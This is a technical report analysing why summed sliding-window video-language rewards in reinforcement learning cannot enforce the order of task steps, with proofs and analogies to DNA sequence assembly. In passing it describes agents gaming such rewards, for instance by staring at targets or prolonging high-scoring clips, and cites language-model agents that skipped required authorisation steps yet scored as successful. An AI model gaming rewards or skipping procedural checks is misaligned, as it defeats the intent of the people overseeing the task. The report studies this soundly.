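# Why summing sliding-window video-language rewards cannot enforce step order across a whole episode

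## What a sliding-window reward is and what it means to enforce step order

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error to control something such as a robot, a simulated body or a video game character. At each moment the agent receives an observation, here a picture, and picks an action. Its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. One complete attempt at a task is an episode, recorded as a sequence of T pictures, or frames. Training shifts the agent's rule for picking actions, its policy, towards behavior that came before a high total reward. If two behaviors earn the same total, training favors neither.

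A sliding-window video-language reward scores how well video of an agent matches a sentence that a person has written to describe the task. A model trained on videos and text compares the sentence with the latest short stretch of frames and returns a score. The window then moves forward one frame, and the model scores it again. The agent's total reward is the sum of these scores. This saves people a good deal of work, but if the sentence asks for several steps in a certain order, the sum hardly changes when the agent does them in a different order.

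### From a sentence to a number

Programmers can write a reward by hand when the task depends on a measurable quantity, such as the angle of a pole that the agent must balance. This is hard for tasks like kneeling or shearing a sheep, and learning a reward from people's ratings is expensive. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) instead takes the reward from CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers. The text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, so pictures and sentences become points in the same space. Training moves images and their captions closer together in that space and moves mismatched pairs apart.

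The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the simplest version of the method, the reward is the similarity between the current frame and the sentence.

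Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid in this way, using sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A human rater looked at 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid did what the sentence described for at least half of the time. The success rate was 100% on five of the eight tasks, 64% on hands on hips, and zero on standing on one leg and on crossing the arms. All eight tasks are postures, which a single picture can show, unlike an activity such as milking a cow, which takes time.

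### Scoring clips instead of pictures

Scoring actions requires a video encoder instead of an image encoder. A widely used one is MineCLIP, which Fan, Wang and colleagues built for the video game Minecraft in *MineDojo* (2022). They trained it on 640,000 pairs of short YouTube clips and the words spoken over them. While the agent plays, MineCLIP works on a window (or clip) of the latest 16 frames. An image encoder turns each frame into a vector of 512 numbers, a second network, the aggregator, combines the 16 vectors into one, and the program compares the result with the vector of the instruction. When a new frame arrives, it replaces the oldest one in the window and the program repeats the calculation. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 frames, so the program can store those vectors and encode only the new frame, which reduces the computation needed to score every window.

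The order of frames within a window can affect the clip's score. Fan and colleagues tried two aggregators. One averages the 16 vectors, which gives the same result if the frames run backwards. The other is a small transformer, a network that can take each frame's position into account. Agents trained with the transformer version hunted cows successfully in 83.5% of test episodes, against none with averaging, although averaging did better at fighting zombies (72.3% against 47.3%). But two actions 100 frames apart never share a window, so no clip score can depend on their order.

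A raw similarity makes an awkward reward, because it has no natural zero. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, who built a successor to MineCLIP named CLIP4MC, use a formula that goes back to *MineDojo*:

r_t = max(P_t − 1/N, 0)

Here r_t is the reward at frame t, which is the clip score of the window ending at that frame. P_t is a probability that measures how well the window fits the instruction compared with a set of competing sentences, called negative prompts. If the task is "shear a sheep", these might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". N is the total number of sentences, including the instruction. To calculate P_t, the program computes the similarity of the window to each sentence, raises e to the power of each similarity, and divides the value for the instruction by the sum of all N values. (This operation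 is the softmax.) If the clip fits the instruction far better than any negative prompt, P_t is near 1. If it fits all the sentences equally well, P_t is 1/N, the same as a random guess. Subtracting 1/N makes the reward 0 at that point, and taking the maximum with 0 changes any negative result to 0. *RL-GPT* (2024) uses the same reward with 31 negative prompts, so N is 32 and 1/N is about 0.03. A window with P_t = 0.5 then scores 0.47, and a window with P_t = 0.02 scores 0.

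The appendix to *MineDojo* reports that without this correction, success at milking a cow fell from 64.5% to 8.6%, and at hunting a cow from 83.5% to zero. A softmax probability never reaches zero, so the uncorrected reward is positive for every window, even one showing only empty grass. The same appendix describes a variant for tasks with a motionless target, such as finding a portal, where agents had learned to stare at the object from a distance. Its reward is the change in probability, P_t − P_(t−1). Summed over an episode, these rewards equal the last probability minus the first, because the intermediate terms cancel.

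The reward r_t depends only on the 16 frames in the window, the instruction and the negative prompts. The same 16 frames therefore get the same score at the start of an episode as at the end, regardless of what happened before them.

What the agent maximises is the total of these scores, in most systems with a discount:

R = r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + … + γ^(T−1) r_T

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward that arrives 100 frames later counts for about 37% as much. The summed reward uses γ = 1, so every clip score has the same weight.

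In practice, clip scores are often combined with other rewards. Jiang and colleagues multiply them by 0.1 and add a bonus of 100 when the simulator registers success. Their episodes last at most 500 frames, so the clip scores cannot add up to more than 50, half the bonus. The bonus depends on the game's internal state, and a robot in a kitchen has no equivalent. Fan and colleagues had no such test for tasks like digging a hole, and MineCLIP was the only source of reward for those tasks. We can learn little about step order from these experiments, since their tasks are single actions such as milking, shearing or fighting. For tasks with several stages, Fan and colleagues suggested feeding the instructions to the reward model one at a time, but they did not try it.

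*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) still used this set-up as a baseline, running MineCLIP on a sliding window of the latest 16 frames. The reward was the model's raw score for the instruction, without the softmax correction, and was 0 until the window had filled. The baseline succeeded 9% to 31% of the time on four Minecraft tasks, compared with 52% to 95% for the paper's own method. The baseline also left out an extra training technique from *MineDojo*, so these figures do not show how well the original *MineDojo* set-up would have done.

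### A variant that averages over windows

In *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, Luo, He and colleagues (2024) score the agent's frames with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures or video by removing noise. They add noise to the frames and have the network estimate that noise twice, once with the instruction and once without. The two estimates tend to differ more when the frames match the instruction, and the size of that difference is one part of the score. The other part is how much the instruction improves the estimate, which they use as a proxy for how natural the behaviour looks.

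A model for still images scores each frame separately, so it cannot measure how fast the agent moves or, in some cases, in which direction. Measuring these requires several consecutive frames, so Luo and colleagues scored windows of frames instead in a version they call Video-TADPoLe.

In a window of n frames, each frame gets its own score. A frame in the middle of an episode belongs to n different windows: it comes first in one of them, second in another, and last in the one that ends with it. Its reward is the average over all of them,

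r_t = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

where s_i is the (rescaled) score that the frame receives as the i-th frame of a window. The reward at a given moment therefore depends on frames shortly after it as well as before. Luo and colleagues tried windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames and found that agents did consistently worse at 8.

Over a whole episode, this reward comes to much the same total, which is again a sum over windows. Each window produces n frame scores, each weighted by 1/n, so every window contributes its average score once, apart from small differences at the two ends of the episode.

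Some newer designs carry information forward. *SOLE-R1* (2026) scores how far the task has advanced at each moment, using a window of recent frames, the first frame of the episode, and the model's own previous score. Because each score depends on the previous one, past events can affect the reward long after they have left the window, so an argument about sums over windows alone does not cover this design.

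### What counts as enforcing the order

The instruction "press the red button, then the green button" has two steps, where a step is one action named in an instruction. A robot arm rests between the buttons and takes 100 frames to press one and return, so the episode has 200 frames. The buttons spring back and no lamp lights up, so the final scene is the same whichever button the arm presses first. With a window of 16 frames, the first full window ends at frame 16 and the last at frame 200, which makes 185 clip scores.

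A reward enforces step order if episodes with the steps in the instructed order earn a reliably higher total than episodes with the same steps in another order. The difference must be reliable because totals also vary for many reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shadow or a slightly faster arm. Suppose red-then-green earns 60.0 and green-then-red earns 59.8, while two equally good red-then-green episodes can differ by 3. The right order earns 0.2 more, but an agent would have great trouble learning to prefer it when totals vary this much.

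Enforcing step order demands more than reaching the right end state or completing every step. In the example, a test of the final scene passes both orders, and it also passes an arm that never moved. A checklist with one box for red and one for green rejects the idle arm, but it still passes green-then-red, which ticks both boxes.

"In order" can itself mean more than one thing. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, discuss a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, an engineer might write

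F(kitchen and F(office))

where F means "at some point from now on". The formula requires an office visit after a kitchen visit, but a robot that goes to the office, the kitchen and the office again satisfies it too. To rule that out, the engineer has to add

(not office) U kitchen

where U means "until": no office before the first kitchen. For the buttons, the troublesome case is green, red, green. It satisfies the loose reading and violates the strict one. With exactly one press of each button the two readings agree, which is a good reason to keep the example that simple.

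The strict reading is the one that matters for safety, because many instructions put a check before an act, such as testing that a cable is dead before cutting it. An agent that cuts first and tests afterwards has completed both steps, and the final scene may well look the same as if it had tested first.

Evidence from language-model agents suggests that tests of outcomes can miss many breaches of procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined agents doing simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, on a benchmark that mainly scores whether the task got done. GPT-5 checked the full transcripts and found at least one breach in 27% to 78% of the recorded successes, depending on the model and the setting. Most of these breaches, such as misquoted policies and invented details, are not about step order, and the agents worked with text and databases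 rather than video. But some are about order, as when an agent skips an authorisation and still gets full marks.

A summed reward can fail to enforce step order even though it covers the whole episode and not only its end. If testing the cable and then cutting it earns the same total as cutting it and then testing it, the agent gets no signal in favour of testing first, however many episodes it trains for.

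## Why rearranging the steps hardly changes the sum

A summed reward adds clip scores regardless of when each clip occurred, so the order of the steps can affect the total only through the few clips that contain parts of two steps. If the scores stay within a narrow range, reordering the steps changes the total only slightly, and a simple formula gives the maximum change. If the robot also returns to the same resting pose between steps, the total does not change at all, even with a better video-language model.

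### Counting the windows that can change

Number the windows of an episode by the frame at which they start, from w_1 to w_(T−k+1), and write s(w) for the clip score of window w. The summed reward is

R = s(w_1) + s(w_2) + … + s(w_(T−k+1))

Suppose we cut the episode into n blocks, one for each step, and play the blocks in a different order. Most windows lie entirely inside one block, so they still contain the same k frames in the same sequence. A window's score depends only on those frames and their sequence, so each of these windows adds the same number to the total as before. Only windows that cross a boundary between blocks can change.

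A window of k frames can lie across a given seam in k − 1 ways: one frame before the seam and k − 1 after it, two before and k − 2 after, and so on. With n − 1 seams, at most (n − 1)(k − 1) windows lie across one. (The number is smaller if a block is so short that a single window covers two seams.)

The rearranged episode has as many frames as the original, and therefore as many windows. The windows inside the blocks are the same in both, so the two episodes also have equally many seam windows. Pair each old seam window with a new one. The scores in a pair differ by at most Δ, the difference between the highest and the lowest clip score. Adding up the pairs gives

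|R_new − R_old| ≤ (n − 1)(k − 1) Δ

This limit, called the seam bound, does not depend on the length of the episode, so longer steps raise the total reward without raising the maximum change that reordering can cause.

In the two-button example, there are two blocks of 100 frames and the window is 16 frames long, so at most 15 of the 185 windows can change. Suppose the clip scores average 0.25 and lie within a range of 0.05. The total is then about 46, and swapping the two presses changes it by at most 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, or 1.6%. The change is that large only if every seam window gets the highest score in one order and the lowest in the other.

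Other differences can also easily mask a difference of 0.75. It averages only 0.004 per window over 185 windows, so a slight lighting change that lowers the average score from 0.250 to 0.246 cancels nearly all of it.

*Codes for DNA Sequence Profiles* (Kiah, Puleo and Milenkovic, 2015), a paper on storing data in DNA, describes a string of letters by how often each possible window of a fixed length occurs in it. This report calls these frequencies window counts. The paper notes that changing one letter removes as many windows as there are letters in a window, and adds the same number of new ones. For video with 16-frame windows, one corrupted frame in the middle of an episode can therefore replace 16 windows, while reversing the order of the two button presses replaces at most 15.

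### What the bound assumes

The derivation rearranges existing footage, whereas a real arm that presses green first has to perform the movement again. The bound therefore carries over to real episodes only if each block looks the same wherever it comes in the episode. The two buttons meet this condition because they spring back and no lamp lights up. If a lamp stayed lit after the first press, the footage of the second press would depend on what came before it. A clock in the picture or a setting sun would also violate the condition.

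Small accidental differences matter less. If slight variations in the arm's path make each window inside a block score up to 0.001 higher or lower than its counterpart, the 170 windows away from the seam can add at most 0.17 to the gap. Such variation is also unlikely to favour one order consistently, because something in the picture would have to differ according to which button came first.

The bound is most useful when the steps are long compared with the window. The table uses the same illustrative scores as before (average 0.25, range 0.05) and 16-frame windows.

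| Steps | Frames per step | Windows | Seam windows (at most) | Total reward | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 6.3 | 0.75 (12%) |
| 2 | 100 | 185 | 15 | 46.3 | 0.75 (1.6%) |
| 2 | 500 | 985 | 15 | 246.3 | 0.75 (0.3%) |
| 5 | 100 | 485 | 60 | 121.3 | 3.00 (2.5%) |
| 10 | 100 | 985 | 135 | 246.3 | 6.75 (2.7%) |

If each step lasts 20 frames, most windows contain parts of both steps, so a model that is sensitive to frame order within a clip has a real chance of rewarding the right order. That chance almost disappears if each step lasts 500 frames.

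The last two rows allow for any rearrangement, including a complete reversal. Many dangerous mistakes are smaller, such as swapping a check with the act that should follow it. Swapping two neighbouring steps disturbs at most three seams: the one before the pair, the one between the two steps and the one after. In the ten-step episode, three seams affect 45 windows, so the swap changes the sum by at most 2.25, which is under 1% of the total.

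The size of Δ matters as much as the number of windows. With the softmax correction and 32 sentences, a clip score can range from 0 to about 0.97, so the bound for the two buttons becomes 15 × 0.97, or about 14.5. If the model recognises a press in a third of the windows, the total might be only about 30, so a bound of 14.5 rules out very little.

But the proof uses only the scores of seam windows, so Δ can stand for the range of those scores alone. Around the seam, the arm is returning from one button and moving towards the other. If the model scores these windows between 0 and 0.05 in either order, the sum again changes by at most 0.75, however high the scores go during the presses.

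### Averaging over windows gives the same sum

The seam bound also covers Video-TADPoLe, the diffusion-model reward that averages each frame's scores over all the windows containing it.

Write q(j, i) for the score of the i-th frame in the window that starts at frame j. The reward of frame t is then

r_t = [q(t, 1) + q(t−1, 2) + … + q(t−k+1, k)] / k

Adding the rewards of all the frames uses every q(j, i) exactly once, always with weight 1/k. The terms can therefore be sorted by window instead of by frame:

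r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T = sum over all windows j of [q(j, 1) + q(j, 2) + … + q(j, k)] / k

Each window's term on the right depends only on the frames in that window, so it is a clip score. The seam bound therefore applies, with the same count of (n − 1)(k − 1) windows.

The first and last k − 1 frames of the episode belong to fewer than k windows. If the program divides by k anyway, the equation is exact. If it divides by the number of windows that contain each frame, frames near the ends count for more, and the first frame, which belongs to only one window, counts k times as much as it otherwise would. The effect is small. Luo and colleagues used episodes of 300 frames, and a window of 4 frames gave their best result for a simulated walking dog. With those settings, only six frames change in weight, and if the episode is split into two steps, 3 of its 297 windows cross the boundary between them.

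In this reward, the difference between two noise estimates has no upper limit, whereas a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. Luo and colleagues pass their scores through a function that grows roughly like a logarithm, which keeps Δ moderate in practice but doesn't fix a limit. They also draw fresh random noise at every frame, so the same window gets a slightly different score each time, and the bound applies to the average total over many draws. They list this randomness as a limitation because agents trained on the same sentence can end up behaving differently. The randomness also makes a small difference between two orders harder to detect.

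### A robot that rests between steps

In one common situation the change is exactly zero. Call the two steps A and B, and suppose the robot holds an identical pose H for at least k − 1 frames before, between and after them. The two possible episodes are

H – A – H – B – H

H – B – H – A – H

and they have the same total length. Every window occurs equally often in both. The proof sorts the windows into those that include a frame of A, those that include a frame of B, and those that show only the resting pose.

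No window includes frames of both A and B. The rest between them lasts at least k − 1 frames, so a window containing that rest and one frame on each side would need at least k + 1 frames.

The earliest window that includes a frame of A ends on A's first frame, and the latest starts on A's last frame, so these windows extend at most k − 1 frames beyond A in either direction. Those extra frames all show the resting pose, H. The windows therefore depend only on A and H, and are the same whether A comes before or after B. The same is true of the windows that include a frame of B.

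The remaining windows contain only H, so they are identical. The two episodes have the same number of windows overall and the same number that touch A or B, so they also have the same number of H-only windows, which completes the proof.

Suppose that in each block of 100 frames, the robot arm holds still for 15 frames, moves for 70, and holds still for the last 15. Of the 185 windows, 85 include part of the movement to the red button and 85 include part of the movement to the green button. The other 15 lie across the seam and show only the resting arm, so they look the same in both orders.

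The argument extends to any number of steps. If the robot rests before and after each one, every order of the steps gives the same window counts. Five steps can be arranged in 120 orders, all with the same summed reward. The rests can differ in length, provided that each lasts at least k − 1 frames and the episodes have the same length.

Nothing in the proof refers to how the model scores a clip. It may use cosine similarity, a softmax or a diffusion model, and it may be far better at recognising actions than any model that exists today. The same windows get the same scores, and the same scores have the same sum. (A discount on later rewards breaks the equality, because it makes a window's contribution depend on its position.)

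The seam bound and the rest-pose result depend on different assumptions. If a model gave one particular seam window a score of 1,000, the seam bound would be useless, but the summed reward still could not distinguish H-A-H-B-H from H-B-H-A-H. The seam bound does not require the robot to rest, so it still holds if the arm goes straight from the red button to the green one.

Other ways of combining the scores fail in the rest-pose case too. The average, the maximum and the mean of the ten highest scores all depend on which scores occur and how often, and these are the same for both orders. A neural network trained to combine the clip scores, or the vectors behind them, also gives the same result unless it receives information about their positions. (Rewards from optimal transport, which match the agent's frames with those of a demonstration, ignore order as well.)

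Without the rests, these rules differ more. For the two buttons, the average score can change by at most 0.75/185, or 0.004, but the maximum can change by the full range of 0.05 if the best-matching window lies across the seam. A trained network has no such limit, since its output might change a lot in response to a few unusual windows. In each case, though, any information about the order comes from the few frames on either side of a seam.

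### What short windows can and cannot express

Linguists and computer scientists have studied the same limitation in strings of symbols. In *Aural Pattern Recognition Experiments and the Subregular Hierarchy*, Rogers and Pullum (2011) ranked patterns by what a listener would need to keep track of. They wanted to improve experiments that compare how humans and other animals recognise patterns of sound. Each level of their ranking corresponds to a kind of robot task.

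The simplest device in their account, a scanner, moves a window of k symbols along the string and rejects the string if the window ever contains a forbidden sequence. A scanner can check that a robot never touches a hot plate, but not that it presses the red button at least once, because every window of an episode in which the robot only rests also occurs in an episode in which it rests, presses the button and rests again.

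A more capable device records which windows occur anywhere in the string. The patterns it can recognise are called "locally testable". They include "at least one red press" but not "exactly one red press", because an episode with two identical presses, separated by enough rest, contains the same kinds of windows as an episode with one.

Counting how often each window occurs solves that problem. A pattern is "locally threshold testable" if it can be recognised from these counts alone, with each count capped at some fixed limit. "Exactly one red press" is locally threshold testable, but "red before green" is not. Rogers and Pullum prove this with a pair of strings built like the two resting-robot episodes, with a filler symbol in place of the resting pose and the two events in opposite orders. Every window occurs equally often in both strings, so raising the limit does not help. Using a longer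 fixed window does not help either, because one can lengthen the filler to match.

Rogers and Pullum also restate a theorem by Thomas that the patterns in this class, those that can be captured by counting windows up to a limit, are the ones first-order logic can define when the only relation between positions is that one comes immediately after the other. The formulas for the robot in the kitchen and the office need more than this relation, because "at some point from now on" can refer to a moment any distance away.

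The usual definition of local testability allows slightly more information than a summed reward does. In *On Separation by Locally Testable and Locally Threshold Testable Languages* (2013), whether a string fits the pattern may also depend on how it begins and ends. That could help with the buttons, since the opening frames might show the arm heading for red. A summed reward cannot use this clue because it treats the opening window like any other. If the arm rests for at least a full window at the start and end of the episode, those windows don't contain the clue at all.

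### The same ambiguity in DNA

Biologists meet this problem when they try to reconstruct a long DNA sequence from short fragments, called reads. The sequencing machine does not record where each read came from, so a program has to order the reads by matching their overlaps. In an idealised version, the program receives every fragment of length L exactly as many times as it occurs in the sequence, which is the same information as the window counts of an episode.

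*Information Theory of DNA Shotgun Sequencing* (Motahari, Bresler and Tse, 2012) describes two patterns that make it impossible to recover the sequence even from this complete collection. In one, the same stretch of L − 1 letters occurs three times, so the two segments between the copies can be swapped without changing any fragment. The resting robot is an example, with pose H as the stretch that repeats before, between and after the steps.

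The other pattern involves two different stretches of L − 1 letters, P and Q, that appear in the order P, Q, P, Q. The segment between the first P and Q can trade places with the segment between the second P and Q. A robot can produce this pattern without returning to a single home position. For example, an arm might pause over a set of tanks (P), scoop up some water, pour it into a covered vessel and pause there (Q). It then returns to the tanks and pauses (P), scoops up some acid, pours it into the vessel and pauses again (Q). Chemists add acid to water because adding water to acid can generate enough heat to make the mixture boil and spatter. If each pause lasts at least k − 1 frames and the cover hides the contents, both orders produce exactly the same windows.

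The condition that rules out both patterns is named after the computer scientist Esko Ukkonen. In *Approximate String Matching with q-grams and Maximal Matches* (1991), Ukkonen studied a distance between strings based on their q-grams, which are windows of q symbols. Such a distance can be zero for two different strings. Kiah and colleagues give the example of 0010 and 1001, which each contain 00, 01 and 10 once.

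Shomorony, Courtade and Tse (2015), in *Do Read Errors Matter for Genome Assembly?*, state the condition as an exact threshold for circular sequences. If the fragments are longer than a critical length, only one sequence fits them. Otherwise, at least one other sequence fits equally well. If alternating repeats are defined broadly enough to include triple repeats, the critical length is one more than the length of the longest alternating repeat. When each fragment is a single letter, every rearrangement of the letters fits. The corresponding video reward scores single frames, as the CLIP reward for a kneeling humanoid does. In that case k − 1 is zero, and shuffling all the frames of an episode would not change the undiscounted total.

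*uShuffle* (Jiang, Anderson and colleagues, 2008), a program for shuffling DNA, uses the same fact. Biologists often compare a real sequence with random ones that have the same short fragments, and uShuffle generates these random sequences. It first draws a map with a point for each distinct stretch of k − 1 symbols and an arrow for each window of k symbols. Each arrow runs from the point for the window's first k − 1 symbols to the point for its last k − 1. The original sequence traces a route that uses every arrow exactly once, and any other such route between the same two endpoints gives a sequence with the same window counts.

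When a robot returns to the same resting pose between steps, that pose is a single point on the map of its episode, and each step is a loop that starts and ends there. A route can take the loops in any order, so five steps have 120 orders with identical windows.

Repeats this long are rare in random sequences. For letters that are independent and equally likely, Motahari and colleagues show that the necessary fragment length is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the sequence's length. A random sequence as long as the human genome, with about 3 billion letters, would need fragments of only about 32 letters. Real DNA is much more repetitive. In *Optimal Assembly for High Throughput Shotgun Sequencing*, Bresler, Bresler and Tse (2013) found a pair of alternating repeats 2,248 letters long in human chromosome 19. Fragments of up to 2,249 letters therefore leave its sequence ambiguous, no matter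 how many a machine reads.

Robot footage resembles the chromosome more than the random string, since many robots are programmed to return to a home position between movements, which puts long repeats into every episode. Engineers who store data in DNA try to avoid such repeats. Gabrys and Milenkovic (2018) show in *Unique Reconstruction of Coded Strings from Multiset Substring Spectra* that, for strings of 1,024 bits, giving up one bit of capacity is enough to make every permitted string recoverable from its 22-bit windows.

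### Adding the scores loses the order even when the windows fix it

The rest-pose result requires identical frames. A simulator can produce these, but a real camera adds a little noise to every frame, so no stretch of 15 frames repeats exactly. Strictly speaking, the windows then do determine the order of the steps. Marcovich and Yaakobi (2019), in *Reconstruction of Strings from their Substrings Spectrum*, attribute to Ukkonen the theorem that if all the stretches of length L − 1 in a string are different, its windows of length L fit together in only one way.

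A program could use the overlap between windows to put the 185 shuffled windows of a button episode back in order. After each window, it would place the one whose first 15 frames match the current window's last 15, until none were left. But a summed reward reduces each window to a single number and adds the numbers, without comparing the overlapping frames that would reveal the order.

A small example from Gabrys and Milenkovic makes the difference clear. The strings 01101 and 11011 both have the three-symbol windows 011, 110 and 101, so no rule that relies on those counts can separate them. With four-symbol windows the counts differ: 01101 contains 0110 and 1101, while 11011 contains 1101 and 1011. A program that received these windows could identify each string with certainty. The summed rewards are

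R(01101) = s(0110) + s(1101)

R(11011) = s(1101) + s(1011)

The window 1101 contributes equally to both totals, so they differ by s(0110) − s(1011). If the model gives these two windows the same score, the totals are equal, even though the windows identify the strings perfectly. If it gives them different scores, the sign of the difference depends on how well each window matches the instruction by itself, which may have nothing to do with which string as a whole has the right order.

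For the robot, otherwise identical windows differ only by camera noise, which a good video-language model should largely ignore. Suppose the noise changes each clip score by at most 0.001 in either direction. The totals of two resting-robot episodes with opposite step orders could then differ by at most 185 × 0.002 = 0.37, and over many episodes the noise would favour neither order.

Noise makes reconstruction harder even for programs that match overlaps. Shomorony and colleagues studied reads with missing letters, which must be long enough to handle nearly identical stretches as well as exact repeats. For most of the genomes they examined, the extra length that guarantees recovery was about three times the largest number of missing letters per read. With that extra length, a program can still recover the whole sequence because it keeps the reads and compares them. A summed reward keeps only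 the total across windows, so no later calculation can recover the sequence from it.

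## When a summed reward still yields the right order, and what an agent does when it does not

A summed reward barely depends on step order when three conditions hold: the robot can do the steps in any order, each step looks the same wherever it comes in the episode, and few windows contain parts of two steps. Many real tasks break at least one of these conditions, and a summed reward can then produce the right order. When all three hold, the agent gains almost nothing from following the right order and can usually earn far more reward by prolonging or repeating whatever the highest-scoring clip shows.

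### Tasks that allow only one order

A robot cannot put a cup into a closed drawer. If the objects in a task make every wrong order physically impossible, any episode that completes all the steps has them in the right order. The reward then only needs to be higher for completing all the steps than for skipping some, and a sum of clip scores can do that.

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, make this an explicit assumption. Their method trains an agent on recorded episodes in which the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. A language model lists K subgoals in order and gives every state a progress index k, from 1 to K. The paper assumes that every successful episode passes through the subgoals in that order. At each moment t, the program adds a bonus:

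γ Φ(t+1) − Φ(t), where Φ(t) = −(t/T)(1/k)

Here T is the maximum length of an episode. The intermediate terms cancel in the discounted sum of these bonuses, so the total depends only on the episode's length and its final index. Gu and colleagues prove that two successful episodes of the same length therefore earn the same total, whatever indices they passed through. An agent that could reach the goal with the subgoals out of order would lose no reward by doing so.

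In the maze tests, walls prevent this. A U-shaped maze has only one route to the goal, and the method reached the goal in 68% of trials, compared with 24% for the same learning algorithm without the bonus. In a larger maze, some language models listed subgoals in dead ends, but the agents still did well, as one would expect if the walls determine the route.

*RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 18 simulated robot tasks into nine with strong physical prerequisites, such as stacking blocks, and nine with a flexible order, such as setting a table. The hard cases lie between these groups, in tasks that can physically be done in several orders when the instruction allows only one. *Remember Smarter* (2026), a paper on memory for robots, includes a real-world task of this kind, in which the robot must press the blue button once, then the purple one twice, then the pink one three times.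 Any other order counts as a failure. The six presses can be made in 60 different orders, and if the robot rests long enough between presses, all 60 have the same summed reward.

### Traces of earlier steps

Suppose a lamp beside the red button lights up when the button is first pressed and stays on. The lamp is then lit throughout the green press if the order is right and dark if it is wrong, so the two episodes no longer contain the same windows. If the model scores each window of the green press 0.02 higher when the lamp is lit, the 85 windows inside the green block add 1.7 to the right order's total, more than twice the 0.75 that the windows across the seam can contribute. This advantage grows with the length of the step, reaching 9.7 if each press takes 500 frames.

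The instruction "press the red button, then the green button" does not mention a lamp, so the model might just as easily score the lit lamp lower, or the lamp might not affect the score. Jiang and colleagues observed that MineCLIP gives similarly high rewards whenever the target object is in the picture, which suggests that the state of a small lamp may not matter much.

An engineer can name the trace in the prompt, for example "pressing the green button while the red lamp is on", and add a negative prompt with the lamp off. Evidence of the earlier press is then visible in the current picture, so a clip model has some chance of detecting it. But one lamp shows only that red was pressed at some point. In the sequence green, red, green, the last press earns the full score, although the episode breaks the strict reading of the instruction. To detect that mistake, the green button must leave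 a trace too.

Many steps leave no visible trace. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for serving food only if the server has washed their hands and not dirtied them since. Washed hands usually look like unwashed ones, and a cable looks the same after a test as before it.

Other traces exist but are out of view. Chen and colleagues describe a robot that has to open a drawer, put an object inside and close it. If the robot closes the empty drawer, the final image looks much like success. A camera mounted on the robot creates the same problem whenever the robot turns away from its earlier work. *RMBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot tasks that require memory, notes that the missing information usually lies in a few observations from arbitrary earlier moments rather than in a window of recent frames. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for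 Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes progress as dependent on history and not directly visible in a single image.

### Steps short enough to share a window

If two steps are close together, one window can contain both. Suppose the robot taps two buttons, one right after the other, and each tap takes 6 frames. The pair takes 12 frames, so 16 − 12 + 1 = 5 of the 16-frame windows contain both taps in full. A model sensitive to frame order can score these windows higher if the robot taps the red button first.

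Whether this helps depends on the size of the scores. If raw similarities vary by 0.05, five windows can change the total by at most 0.25, which ordinary variation easily hides. With the softmax correction, a score can reach about 0.97, so the same five windows could add nearly 5. An agent could learn from that in a short episode where little else scores above zero. MineCLIP's averaging version cannot provide this signal because it ignores frame order.

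Windows like these reward one step for coming directly after another, which is not always the instruction's purpose. Suppose the instruction is "test the cable, fetch the cutter, cut the cable", and the model gives a bonus for each pair of neighbouring steps that matches it. The instructed order earns two bonuses. Fetching the cutter, testing and then cutting is just as safe but earns none, because neither pair matches. Fetching, cutting and then testing is dangerous, yet it earns one bonus because cutting directly follows fetching. The instructed order still earns the most, but an agent that has not yet found it learns to prefer the dangerous order to the safe alternative.

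### Discounting favours the higher-scoring step

Discounting makes the total reward depend on the order of the steps, but it favors doing the steps with larger rewards first, whether or not that is the correct order.

Suppose every window of the red press scores 0.30, every window of the green press scores 0.25, and γ is 0.99. Each press has 85 windows of its own, and the 15 windows across the seam score the same in both orders, so we can leave them out. The discounted weights of the first 85 windows add up to 57.4. The second press starts 100 frames later, so its weights are smaller by a factor of 0.99^100, or 0.37, and add up to 21.0. The two totals are

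red first: 0.30 × 57.4 + 0.25 × 21.0 = 22.5

green first: 0.25 × 57.4 + 0.30 × 21.0 = 20.7

The agent earns 1.8 more by pressing red first, which happens to be the correct order. If the green press had the higher score, perhaps because the green button is larger or better lit, the agent would earn 1.8 more by pressing green first. With more steps of equal length, the discounted total is highest when the agent does the steps in order from highest score to lowest. The instruction can influence which order earns the most only through the clip scores, which measure how well a few frames match the sentence, not whether their step should come first.

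### Rewards that rise with each step

An engineer might try to fix the order by paying more for later steps. Dang and Edelkamp (2023), in *CLIP-Motion*, split each robot task into a sequence of n motions and reward an action that matches motion number I with

r = I/n

The sequence for opening a drawer is "reach the handle, hook the handle, pull the drawer, drawer is open", and its steps earn rewards of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A version of CLIP that Dang and Edelkamp fine-tuned on 100,000 examples per task finds the matching motion by comparing the pictures before and after the action with a description of each motion. Actions that match no motion earn nothing.

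They chose rising rewards to encourage the agent to follow the sequence. But the sum depends only on how many frames the agent spends on each motion. With 25 frames per motion, the total is 62.5 in any order, while 100 frames of the last motion would earn 100. The agent does best to reach the last stage as soon as possible and stay there. It goes through the earlier stages because a gripper cannot pull a drawer that it has not hooked. (A second version of the method reads positions from the simulator and checks such preconditions directly.)

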